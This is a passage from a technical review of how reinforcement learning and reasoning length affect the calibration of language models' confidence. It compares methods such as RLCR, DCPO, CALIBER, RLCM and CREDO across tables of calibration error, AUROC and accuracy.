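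*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for whole outputs. It shows that the reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct output, and concludes that overconfidence is built into the method. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because spreading the probability over several correct outputs gives the same reward. But lowering the probability of an answer that is more likely right than wrong never increases the reward.

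RLVR also has little effect on a token whose likelihood, *π*, is already near 1. The update to a sampled token's logit is proportional to 1 − *π*, which is only 0.001 when *π* is 0.999. A penalty for a wrong answer therefore acts almost entirely on the trace, changing which answers the model reaches but not how likely each one is at the end. The training also can't select less confident traces if the model hardly ever writes one, as Yaldiz and colleagues found.

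Ma and colleagues measured how GRPO training changes Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. On five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 49.0 to 60.4 percent. The ECE of a score computed from token probabilities fell from 31.1 to 24.8 percent. This drop is smaller than the gain in accuracy, so it does not mean that the model became more cautious. The AUROC of this score fell from 0.796 to 0.749, and the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell further, from 0.609 to 0.532.

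Ma and colleagues also tried to repair the trained model with a small neural network that predicts correctness from statistics of the token probabilities. Such a network can change the order of the scores, so it could in principle do better than rescaling, but its AUROC was only 0.575. They take this as a sign that RLVR has distorted the model's internal representations. However, the raw token score still had an AUROC of 0.749, so it seems at least as likely that the network was poorly fitted.

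### Training the answer token

Yaldiz and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the right answers. They used 500 labelled examples for each task and also tested the models on related tasks they weren't trained on, OpenBookQA and XSTest. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with their proposed calibration-aware method in the last column.

| | Before training | Supervised | RLVR | Calibration-aware RLVR |
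|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, ECE | 16.8% | 6.0% | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 80.5% | 81.3% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| OpenBookQA, ECE | 7.2% | 4.3% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| OpenBookQA, accuracy | 91.6% | 91.8% | 94.4% | 95.6% |
| Moderation, ECE | 17.3% | 3.9% | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Moderation, accuracy | 81.8% | 88.1% | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| XSTest, ECE | 15.5% | 6.8% | 13.5% | 6.4% |
| XSTest, accuracy | 83.6% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 88.7% |

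On CommonsenseQA, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 2.0 points and the error rate by 3.3 points, so the gain in accuracy is enough to explain the better calibration. Supervised fine-tuning lowered ECE to 6.0 percent, and ECE stayed low on the unfamiliar tasks.

The supervised models' better calibration than the RLVR models' may come from the training loss or from answering without a trace. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the negative log-probability of the right answer, which is a proper scoring rule. But without a trace, the answer token also has no stated conclusion to copy, and Welch and colleagues found much better ranking under that condition without any training. Calibration figures for the untrained model answering directly would help to separate the two explanations, but Yaldiz and colleagues do not report any. The results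 do show that a calibrated likelihood is available without a trace, though accuracy on CommonsenseQA is 2.5 points lower.

Their own method keeps the trace. It applies the usual GRPO update to every token except the answer token, which gets a separate loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$$

The second term is the cross-entropy between the model's probabilities for the *K* options and a target, with a weight *λ* of 0.001. The target puts all the probability on the model's answer if it is right and gives every option 1/*K* if it is wrong. The even target avoids the risk that a direct penalty on the wrong label would push its probability below another option's, making the final answer contradict the trace.

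This loss still produces a large gradient on a saturated token. For a wrong answer with probability 0.999 among five options, the gradient on the logit is 0.999 − 0.2, or about 0.8 before weighting, compared with 0.001 under the ordinary update.

On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 14.8 percent under ordinary RLVR to 10.6 percent, but accuracy also fell by 1.4 points. On OpenBookQA and XSTest, ECE fell and accuracy rose. Results for the smaller models were similar, though Qwen3-4B lost 2.7 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA. All these figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Yaldiz and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its test-set results.

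Even a model that minimised the loss perfectly would remain overconfident. If an answer has a chance *m* of being right given its trace, the average target for its token is

$$\pi^*=m+\frac{1-m}{K}$$

With two labels and *m* = 0.7, the best likelihood is 0.85, which exceeds *m* by 0.15. On average, this excess equals the error rate divided by *K*. For Qwen3-8B on the moderation data, it is 5.8 points, most of the model's 7.1 percent calibration error. This is an error of scale, so rescaling should remove much of it, and isotonic regression did lower the calibration error to 3.8 percent.

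Other attempts to train token likelihoods have had less success. C²GSPG builds a confidence score computed from token probabilities into the RLVR objective. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, it raised that score's AUROC from 0.749 under GRPO to 0.815, but lowered ECE only from 24.8 to 23.0 percent and reduced accuracy by 2.8 points. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotPotQA with rewards based on the length-normalised likelihood of the whole output. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted answers averaged over all thresholds. It fell from 0.55 to 0.47 on HotPotQA questions but stayed between 0.46 and 0.49 on unfamiliar tasks, where ordinary RLVR had 0.48. Agreement among eight samples from the ordinary RLVR model gave 0.37 and 0.38 without calibration training.

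### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Most methods that train confidence leave the answer token alone and have the model state a number. The one most often used for comparison is RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For a stated confidence *q* and an outcome *z* of 1 or 0, its reward is

$$z-(q-z)^2$$

All the tokens, including those of the trace, share this reward. Ma and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration in an overconfident model. If more confident outputs are also more often right, training for accuracy shifts probability towards them and raises average confidence, while training for calibration has to lower it. They prove that the two gradients then point in opposing directions. In their tests on the AIME 2024 problems, RLCR reduced the ECE of the stated confidence from GRPO's 51.5 percent to 22.4 percent,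 but accuracy fell from 40.0 to 32.8 percent.

Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), gives the two parts of the output separate rewards. The tokens of the trace and answer get the correctness reward. The tokens of the stated confidence *c* get

$$-\left|\,c-\bigl(\lambda\bar z+(1-\lambda)z\bigr)\right|$$

where *z̄* is the share of right answers among all the outputs for that question. Because *z̄* averages over several outputs, it is a steadier target than a single 0 or 1. Qwen3-8B reached an accuracy of 60.8 percent over the five mathematics sets, level with GRPO, and an ECE of 12.8 percent. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation but kept the other parts, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent and ECE doubled to 25.8.

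The reward is flawed, though, because expected absolute error is smallest at the median of the target, not its mean. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right, *z̄* is 0.7 and the two parts have equal weight, stating 0.85 earns the highest expected reward.

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, has the model state its confidence before the trace and again after the answer, and rewards each number separately. The reward for the early number depends on its squared distance from the share of right answers among all outputs for the question. The reward for the late number depends on its squared distance from the outcome of that one answer. Both are proper scoring rules. CALIBER adds these rewards to a correctness reward for the answer, without DCPO's token-level separation.

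Adding them caused a difficulty because GRPO learns from differences between outputs for the same question, and the early number has the same target in every output. If the model gives nearly the same number each time, its reward barely varies and the other rewards outweigh it. Finlay and colleagues therefore first trained only the early number, for 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one. The table compares the late number with the number the same models gave after ordinary RLVR. The familiar task is BigMathDigits, which has numerical mathematics problems.

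| | RLVR, 7B | CALIBER, 7B | RLVR, 30B | CALIBER, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits, ECE | 21.1% | 2.8% | 16.2% | 2.2% |
| BigMathDigits, AUROC | 0.502 | 0.806 | 0.528 | 0.797 |
| BigMathDigits, accuracy | 78.9% | 78.0% | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| GPQA, ECE | 60.9% | 9.3% | 40.0% | 2.5% |
| GPQA, accuracy | 38.6% | 38.2% | 59.9% | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA, ECE | 31.7% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 11.1% |
| TriviaQA, accuracy | 64.5% | 63.0% | 57.4% | 57.0% |
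| SimpleQA, ECE | 78.9% | 29.6% | 94.2% | 39.9% |
| SimpleQA, accuracy | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The improvement in AUROC shows that the models learned more than their average accuracy. On GPQA, however, the 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC was only 0.585, so distinguishing right answers from wrong ones contributed little to its low ECE there. Every method in the comparison failed on SimpleQA, which consists of obscure factual questions.

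Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets to test whether each number needs its own. On BigMathDigits, the smaller model did about equally well either way. On all three unfamiliar tasks, both models had a higher ECE with the targets swapped. For the 7-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA, ECE was 52.9 percent with the swap and 29.6 percent without it.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, 2026) separates the answer from the confidence completely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first answers the questions and is then trained to state its uncertainty separately, so the training cannot reduce accuracy. The training target comes from sampling several answers, measuring how widely their meanings vary, and converting that measure to a probability by Platt scaling. On GSM8K, which was not in the training data, ECE was 3.2 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for a model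 trained with a Brier reward based on correctness. AUROC was 0.67 for both models, so they ranked answers about equally well and their confidence differed almost entirely in scale.

### Rewarding a margin along the trace

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, read confidence from a probe, a small neural network that takes the model's internal state as input. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), works as follows:

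1. It cuts each trace at several points and has the model give a final answer from each point several times.
2. The share of right answers at a cut estimates how promising the trace is so far. The probe learns to predict this share.
3. The margin reward is the probe's average output at cuts where at least half the answers were right, minus its average at the other cuts.
4. The model's total reward is 1 or −1 for the final answer plus a tenth of the margin.

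Calibration comes from the probe's own training, which uses a proper scoring rule. The margin is not a proper scoring rule, since it is largest when the probe outputs only 0 and 1. The margin reward changes the reasoning model so that the probe can more easily tell promising stretches of a trace from unpromising ones.

Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics. For comparison, they also fitted a probe to a model after ordinary GRPO.

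| | GRPO, ECE | RLCM, ECE | GRPO, accuracy | RLCM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mathematics sets | 13.0% | 9.1% | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.0% | 5.1% | 38.0% | 38.9% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 15.4% | 14.5% | 49.0% | 49.7% |
| GPQA (science) | 5.4% | 4.4% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

The choice of output seems to matter more than the margin. On the mathematics sets, ECE was 18.9 percent for the number stated after RLCR and 23.2 percent for C²GSPG's token-based score. Both were worse than a probe on a model with no calibration reward. C²GSPG's score was also off by 49.9 percent on programming. Rewarding intermediate points helped too. On AIME 2025, ECE was 12.3 percent with the margin, 17.1 percent with a Brier reward at the same cuts, and 31.7 percent with a Brier reward only at the end.

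### A probability of writing the answer or a report about it

DCPO, CALIBER and RLCM improve a number separate from the answer, and their papers make no claim about the answer token's likelihood. Only methods like that of Yaldiz and colleagues are designed to calibrate the likelihood itself, and when they succeed, they change what the likelihood means.

Suppose a question has two possible labels, and the one that the trace supports has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model gives that label a likelihood of 1, it always writes it and is right 70 percent of the time. If training lowers the likelihood to 0.7 and the program samples the token, three outputs in ten give the other label, and accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. Always picking the most likely token avoids this loss, but the model then writes the supported label every time, so the answer token's 0.7 likelihood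 serves as a confidence report and no longer matches how often the model writes that label.

The likelihood of the answer token can express confidence only in a limited way. With two labels, it cannot fall below 0.5 without changing the answer. When the answer is "408" or a line of code, lowering its likelihood means raising the likelihood of other text that there is no reason to generate. For longer answers, Yaldiz and colleagues suggest asking the model whether its answer is correct and applying their loss to the token that gives its judgement.

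Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, do something very similar. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, *H* and *L*, for a slot after the answer and takes

$$c=\frac{P(H)}{P(H)+P(L)}$$

as the confidence. This is a token likelihood in the same sense as P(True), but training ties it to correctness by squared error, and the answer's own tokens remain free to be as predictable as the trace makes them. Because nothing is sampled in the slot, the error can adjust the probability directly instead of passing through a reward. In one run with Qwen3-8B on seven mathematics sets, accuracy was 75.3 percent, ECE 9.4 percent and AUROC 0.933. GRPO averaged 70.6 percent, 19.9 percent and 0.775 with a stated number.

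Part of that gap arises because models tend to write the same few numbers. When Fan and colleagues replaced the digit the GRPO model wrote with an average of the possible digits, weighted by the model's probabilities for them, AUROC rose to 0.864 without retraining. Token probabilities can therefore be informative where the model rates its answer, even when the probabilities of the answer's own tokens are saturated.

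CREDO's target also blends the single outcome with the average for the question, and Fan and colleagues prove that this pulls the score towards the average. Suppose the weights are equal, there are eight outputs per question, and the model solves a question one time in ten. An answer that is certain to be right, such as the factor of 8,051 that the model had checked by multiplication, would then get about 0.61.

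How well calibrated a model's stated confidence is depends on how closely new questions resemble the training questions. On programming problems, DCPO's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 15.3 percent after training on programming and 33.0 percent after training on mathematics. RLCR's ECE was 7.5 and 22.8 percent, respectively. CREDO, trained on programming and tested on mathematics, had an ECE of 11.7 percent.

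## Whether further reasoning makes confidence more trustworthy

A model might also give better confidence estimates without extra training if it reasoned for longer. Two studies seem to disagree. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models become better calibrated as their traces progress. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that models become more overconfident when they reason more deeply, especially on questions they get wrong.

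Both studies measured stated confidence, which may not change with token likelihood. A model can write "70 percent" next to an answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.99. Neither study therefore directly tested whether more reasoning makes the likelihood of the answer's own tokens more trustworthy. In experiments by Welch and colleagues, that likelihood rose along both right and wrong traces.

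### Reasoning as a search for alternatives

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary assistant models from the same four families, using 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, and the other four come from the multiple-choice tests SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. They prompted each model to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then to choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three metrics (ECE, Brier score and AUROC).

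The factual questions are the most informative because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. On TriviaQA, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was right 72.7 percent of the time with an ECE of 4.2 percent, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was right 71.8 percent of the time with an ECE of 12.9 percent. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than GLM-4 and still had a lower ECE, so better answers can't explain the reasoning models' lower ECEs.

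The DeepSeek model was still far from calibrated on harder questions. It got only 49.1 percent of NonambigQA right, with an ECE of 19.5 percent. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 69 percent on NonambigQA and at most 77 percent on TriviaQA. Its average confidence would then differ by at most 8 points between the two sets, although its accuracy differed by 24 points.

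Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces after every tenth of their tokens and asked the model for an answer and a confidence level at each cut. On the factual questions, calibration improved steadily along the trace in almost every reasoning model they tested. The ordinary models showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before any reasoning.

They then had GPT-4.1 remove parts of the DeepSeek model's finished traces, and asked the model to answer again from the edited text.

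| Trace | TriviaQA, ECE | TriviaQA, AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE | NonambigQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% | 0.782 | 19.5% | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about confidence | 6.3% | 0.763 | 18.7% | 0.718 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 10.9% | 0.837 | 26.2% | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 16.1% | 0.734 | 34.1% | 0.728 |
| No trace | 15.0% | 0.689 | 35.9% | 0.618 |

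Without the alternatives and backtracking, ECE was about as bad as with no trace, although accuracy did not fall. Removing the hedging phrases had a mixed effect. On TriviaQA, the model then chose a confidence of either 95 or 65 percent almost every time. These values were too high on average but separated right answers from wrong ones better than before.

The pruned traces contain only passages that support the final answer, so high confidence is a reasonable response to them. The experiment is good evidence that stated confidence depends on the alternatives in the trace, but weaker evidence that a model would be just as overconfident after writing a straightforward argument itself.

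In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) studied a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model that overstated its confidence when it answered immediately. Forcing it to write a long trace first made its stated confidence much more informative, even on simple factual questions. They suggest this happens because the trace explores alternative answers, much as drawing many samples would. A second model that saw only the trace arrived at very similar confidences, so the stated number may be little more than a summary of the alternatives in the trace.

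On this account, extra length should help only if it brings up something new. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues also found that making models continue by adding "Wait," to the end of finished traces did not reliably improve calibration. Showing ordinary models three examples of traces that explore and backtrack did help. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 to 2.9 percent, but it had been 8.4 percent with the prompt from the main experiment, so the 15.0 percent baseline probably exaggerates the gain.

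### Turning up the reasoning effort

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models, but could properly vary the amount of reasoning in only two, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran both at low, medium and high effort on five question sets and asked for a confidence score between 0 and 100. For Claude, they set token budgets to approximate OpenAI's three levels.

Going from low to high effort on GPQA's science questions raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5, averaged over the two models. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA's obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly, while ECE rose considerably more. Calibration improved on average across all five sets, so the paper's headline claim about growing overconfidence is based on particular sets and groups of questions.

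Confidence probably rose on GPQA too. If the models were overconfident throughout and their confidence had stayed the same, ECE would have fallen by 10.8 points, the full gain in accuracy. It fell by only about half that, which implies that average confidence rose by about 5 points. Calibration improved because accuracy rose by more than confidence did.

Mei and colleagues also measured ECE on only the questions that a model got wrong at all three effort levels. Between low and high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average confidence, and even a perfectly calibrated model could show this rise. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 50 percent on each of 100 questions at low effort, and it gets 50 right. At high effort, its stated confidence is 90 percent on each, and it gets 90 right, including the original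 50. The model is calibrated both times, but its confidence on the ten questions it never gets right rises from 50 to 90 percent. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of growing overconfidence because it includes the right answers.

A model can also use further reasoning to check its confidence. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence in the same answer. In one example, a model had dated an artist's commission to 1961, largely by guessing from biographical details, and reported 75 percent confidence. The correct year was 1969. When asked to find flaws in the trace, the model lowered its confidence to 20 percent.

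This kind of review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. A neutral request to reconsider slightly raised the average ECE, while a request to look for flaws lowered it. Some of that improvement may come from generally lower confidence, which helps any overconfident model whether or not it finds its real mistakes. A ranking measure such as AUROC would help show whether the model had found them, but the study mainly measures calibration and accuracy.

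### Token probabilities and sampled answers along the trace

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) compares token likelihoods at each reasoning step with whether the final answer was right, using one trace from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 300 GSM8K problems. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 18.6 percent at the first step to 31.2 percent at the eighth. On the face of it, token likelihoods become less trustworthy as reasoning continues.

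The arithmetic suggests a duller explanation. Zhao converted the average log-probability of a step's tokens, $\bar\ell$, into a confidence with

$$\sigma(\bar\ell+1.5)$$

The confidence score cannot exceed 0.818, even if every token has a probability of 1. At the first step, all 300 confidences lay between 0.802 and 0.818, so the ECE of about 18.6 percent is roughly the gap between those confidences and the model's accuracy of 63 percent. Only 42 problems needed eight steps by one of the paper's counts, and only 25 by another. If confidence was still about 0.81 at the eighth step, an ECE of 31.2 percent means that the model got roughly half of those problems right. The rise in ECE may therefore show only that problems with long solutions are harder. Zhao's test for a trend across the eight steps was also far from significant (*p* = 0.45).

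In the more useful part of the study, Zhao sampled five continuations after each step and computed the entropy of their final answers. Zhao calls a trace monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

| Model and problems | Accuracy, entropy never rises | Accuracy, entropy rises at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 of GSM8K | 93.2% | 81.7% |
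| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 72.3% | 37.6% |

On MATH-500, accuracy also fell with the number of rises, to 43.4 percent with one, 24.2 percent with two and 9.7 percent with three or more. A rise means that a step made the answer less certain after earlier steps had seemed to be settling it, so repeated rises are a plausible sign that the reasoning is going wrong.

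The first row probably overstates the effect. The same model answered 63 percent of the 300 problems correctly but about 90 percent of the full set, and Zhao does not explain the difference. In three further samples of 300 problems, the gap averaged 9.1 points, close to the 11.5 points on the full set.

By contrast, the total fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no relation to correctness (a rank correlation of −0.06). Zhao suggests that some traces converge quickly on a wrong answer. The starting entropy probably matters too. If all five continuations agree at the first step, entropy starts at zero, so an easy problem can have a total fall of zero. A large fall requires initial disagreement, which is more common on hard problems.

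Traces on easy problems also count as monotone, so the entropy pattern may partly measure difficulty. Zhao checked this by controlling for trace length, question length and agreement among three complete traces. The odds of a right answer were still about 2.4 times as high for monotone traces as for other traces. But the entropy pattern was slightly worse than agreement at choosing which answers to keep. When each method kept the best 73.7 percent of the 300 problems, accuracy was 68.8 percent with the entropy pattern and 70.6 percent with agreement. Agreement also used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem compared with about 1,500 for the entropy pattern.

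### A trained judgement that reads the trace

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether it can answer a question. Their score, much like P(True), is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The training labels came from checking the model's own answers to trivia questions. They then tested the score on 440 MATH problems, showing the model more and more of its own trace.

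| Part of the trace shown | AUROC | Average score of right minus wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| First 25% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| First 50% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| First 75% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.32 |

This is strong evidence that a trace can make a confidence score more informative. More than half of the total gain in AUROC comes in the last quarter of the trace, where the model usually finishes its calculation and states the answer. The likelihoods of the answer's own tokens approach 1 near the end of a trace, but in this result the end also provides the most evidence about correctness.

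The same score is much less reliable when the model is consistently wrong. Fu and colleagues found 1,149 trivia questions on which all 16 sampled answers were wrong. When fewer than about a fifth of the answers matched each other, the score averaged 0.41. On the 31 questions where more than about four fifths matched, it averaged 0.81. The score still rose with agreement among the answers, even after training on correctness.

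Text placed before the question also changed the score. On 1,460 trivia questions, the average score was 0.60 with no added text, 0.68 after a correct sentence about the question's subject, and 0.77 after an incorrect one, although the incorrect sentence slightly lowered accuracy. Unrelated words cut the average to 0.18 but slightly raised accuracy. A fluent trace full of relevant but false statements could therefore raise this kind of confidence without making the answer more likely to be correct. This did not spoil the ranking on MATH, perhaps because a mathematical trace can contain visible errors, whereas the model may be unable to tell that a statement about an obscure fact is false.

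### Opinions that move further in the same direction

On questions without a quick answer key, researchers can still test whether reasoning changes beliefs in a sensible way. A Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction of its next change, by the martingale rule. He and colleagues turned this into a regression. They had GPT-4o read a model's reasoning and estimate the belief it expressed, from 0 to 1, at successive steps. They then fitted

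$$b_{\text{posterior}}-b_{\text{prior}}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,b_{\text{prior}}+\varepsilon$$

over many questions. The Martingale Score is the slope *β*₁, which should be zero. If it is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 will on average change by 0.05 more in the upward direction than a belief of 0.3. He and colleagues call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

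The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with three system prompts. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 slopes were positive. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts of real events, 0.086 for decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper, and 0.103 for contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 with no prompt.

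These slopes apply to a single step of reasoning, so even small ones can compound over several steps. The regression predicts no change at one level of belief, and each step multiplies a belief's distance from that level by 1 + *β*₁. If the slope stayed the same for five steps, the distance would grow by about 63 percent on the ChangeMyView questions and 20 percent on the forecasts.

Random error in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain the positive slopes. If a rating of the first belief is too high by chance, the measured change is too low, which pushes the slope below zero. A systematic difference in wording is harder to rule out. A model may open with a cautious sentence and end with a firm one even if it would have given the same answer throughout.

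A positive slope can also be appropriate, since reasoning should move a model's initial estimates away from 0.5 if they were too close to it. We can check this for the forecasts because we eventually learn what happened. Across the combinations of model and prompt, those with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score from always answering 50 percent, and a slope of 0.04 corresponded to a score above 0.25. This supports the view that a positive slope is a mistake, at least for forecasting. For the paper decisions the evidence is unclear, because the study reports a link with accuracy in its results section but says in its limitations section that it did not demonstrate one.

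### Strong first answers that survive the reasoning

In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) used token likelihoods to measure the starting beliefs of Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B. They computed the probability of each multiple-choice option before any reasoning and treated low entropy over the options as a strong belief.

Their detailed analysis covers Mistral on the everyday questions of CommonsenseQA. When the model began with a strong belief, reasoning rarely changed whether its answer was right. The traces were shorter, stated a conclusion outright more often, gave fewer reasons against the other options and were more likely to support the original answer. When the model is confidently wrong, further reasoning of this kind mostly adds text supporting the wrong answer.

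A strong belief that does not change during reasoning isn't necessarily biased, because a well-informed person also seldom changes a confident answer. Nor would it raise the Martingale Score, which measures predictable changes in belief. But Wan and colleagues also gave models traces written by a different model, choosing traces with enough information to support an answer that the model reading them had not favoured. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo followed Mistral's traces 50 percent of the time when its own belief was strong and 78 percent when it was weak. Mistral followed OLMo's traces 51 and 83 percent of the time, respectively.

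This differs sharply from Yaldiz and colleagues' swaps, in which Qwen3 models nearly always adopted the borrowed trace's label. Those models can write long traces before answering, whereas the three here are older, ordinary assistants. How much of the original preference the final likelihood retains may therefore vary by model, which would also help explain why the likelihood ranks answers well in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

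The effect of reasoning also depends on the task. On AQuA's algebra problems, reasoning raised OLMo's accuracy from 24.4 to 52.8 percent and Mistral's from 21.7 to 34.3 percent. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral's accuracy fell slightly, from 71.1 to 69.0 percent. Working through a calculation can expose a wrong first guess, but reasoning about everyday life may draw on the same associations that produced the guess.

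### Separating the explanations

Changes in accuracy explain much of the pattern in Mei and colleagues' results. More reasoning effort seems to have raised confidence on both GPQA and SimpleQA, but accuracy rose enough to improve calibration only on GPQA. In the 2026 version, they describe their benchmarks as focused on knowledge-intensive tasks, where more reasoning often can't supply a missing fact.

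Changes in accuracy can't explain the results of Yoon and colleagues, because accuracy barely changed on their factual questions. The more likely reason for the apparent conflict is that they compared a full trace with little or no trace, while Mei and colleagues compared a lot of reasoning with somewhat less. Considering a few alternatives may correct a hasty confidence estimate, after which further reasoning may help less or make the model more confident in a conclusion it has already reached. Adding "Wait," didn't reliably improve calibration, which also supports this explanation. But the studies used different models, questions and prompts, and only Yoon and colleagues told every model to reason about its confidence before stating it.

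Different confidence measures could give conflicting results even within a single trace. As a model writes down alternatives, its stated confidence may fall towards its accuracy while the likelihood of its answer tokens rises towards 1. None of these studies recorded both measures along the same traces of a reasoning model.

An experiment to separate the explanations could use one open-weight reasoning model with 1,000 obscure factual questions and 1,000 mathematics problems:

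1. The model writes a trace for each question, and the experimenter cuts it at a randomly chosen point. Random cuts matter because traces left to run their natural length are longer on harder questions.
2. From each cut, the trace continues in three ways, all with the same number of tokens: ordinary reasoning, a search for alternatives, and repetition of the current conclusion with no new argument.
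3. At the cut and at the end of each continuation, the experimenter records the answer-token likelihood, the stated confidence, P(True) and the agreement among fresh continuations.
4. For each measure, the experimenter compares the change in average confidence with the change in accuracy over all questions, and computes AUROC separately for the two kinds of question.

Questions on which the answer stays the same also need a separate analysis, because accuracy on them cannot change. If the answer-token likelihood rises as much after repetition as after ordinary reasoning, the rise reflects commitment to the answer. If only the search for alternatives brings stated confidence closer to accuracy, the improvement comes from exploration rather than length. With 1,000 questions of each kind, the standard error of each accuracy figure is at most 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect changes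 as large as those on GPQA.
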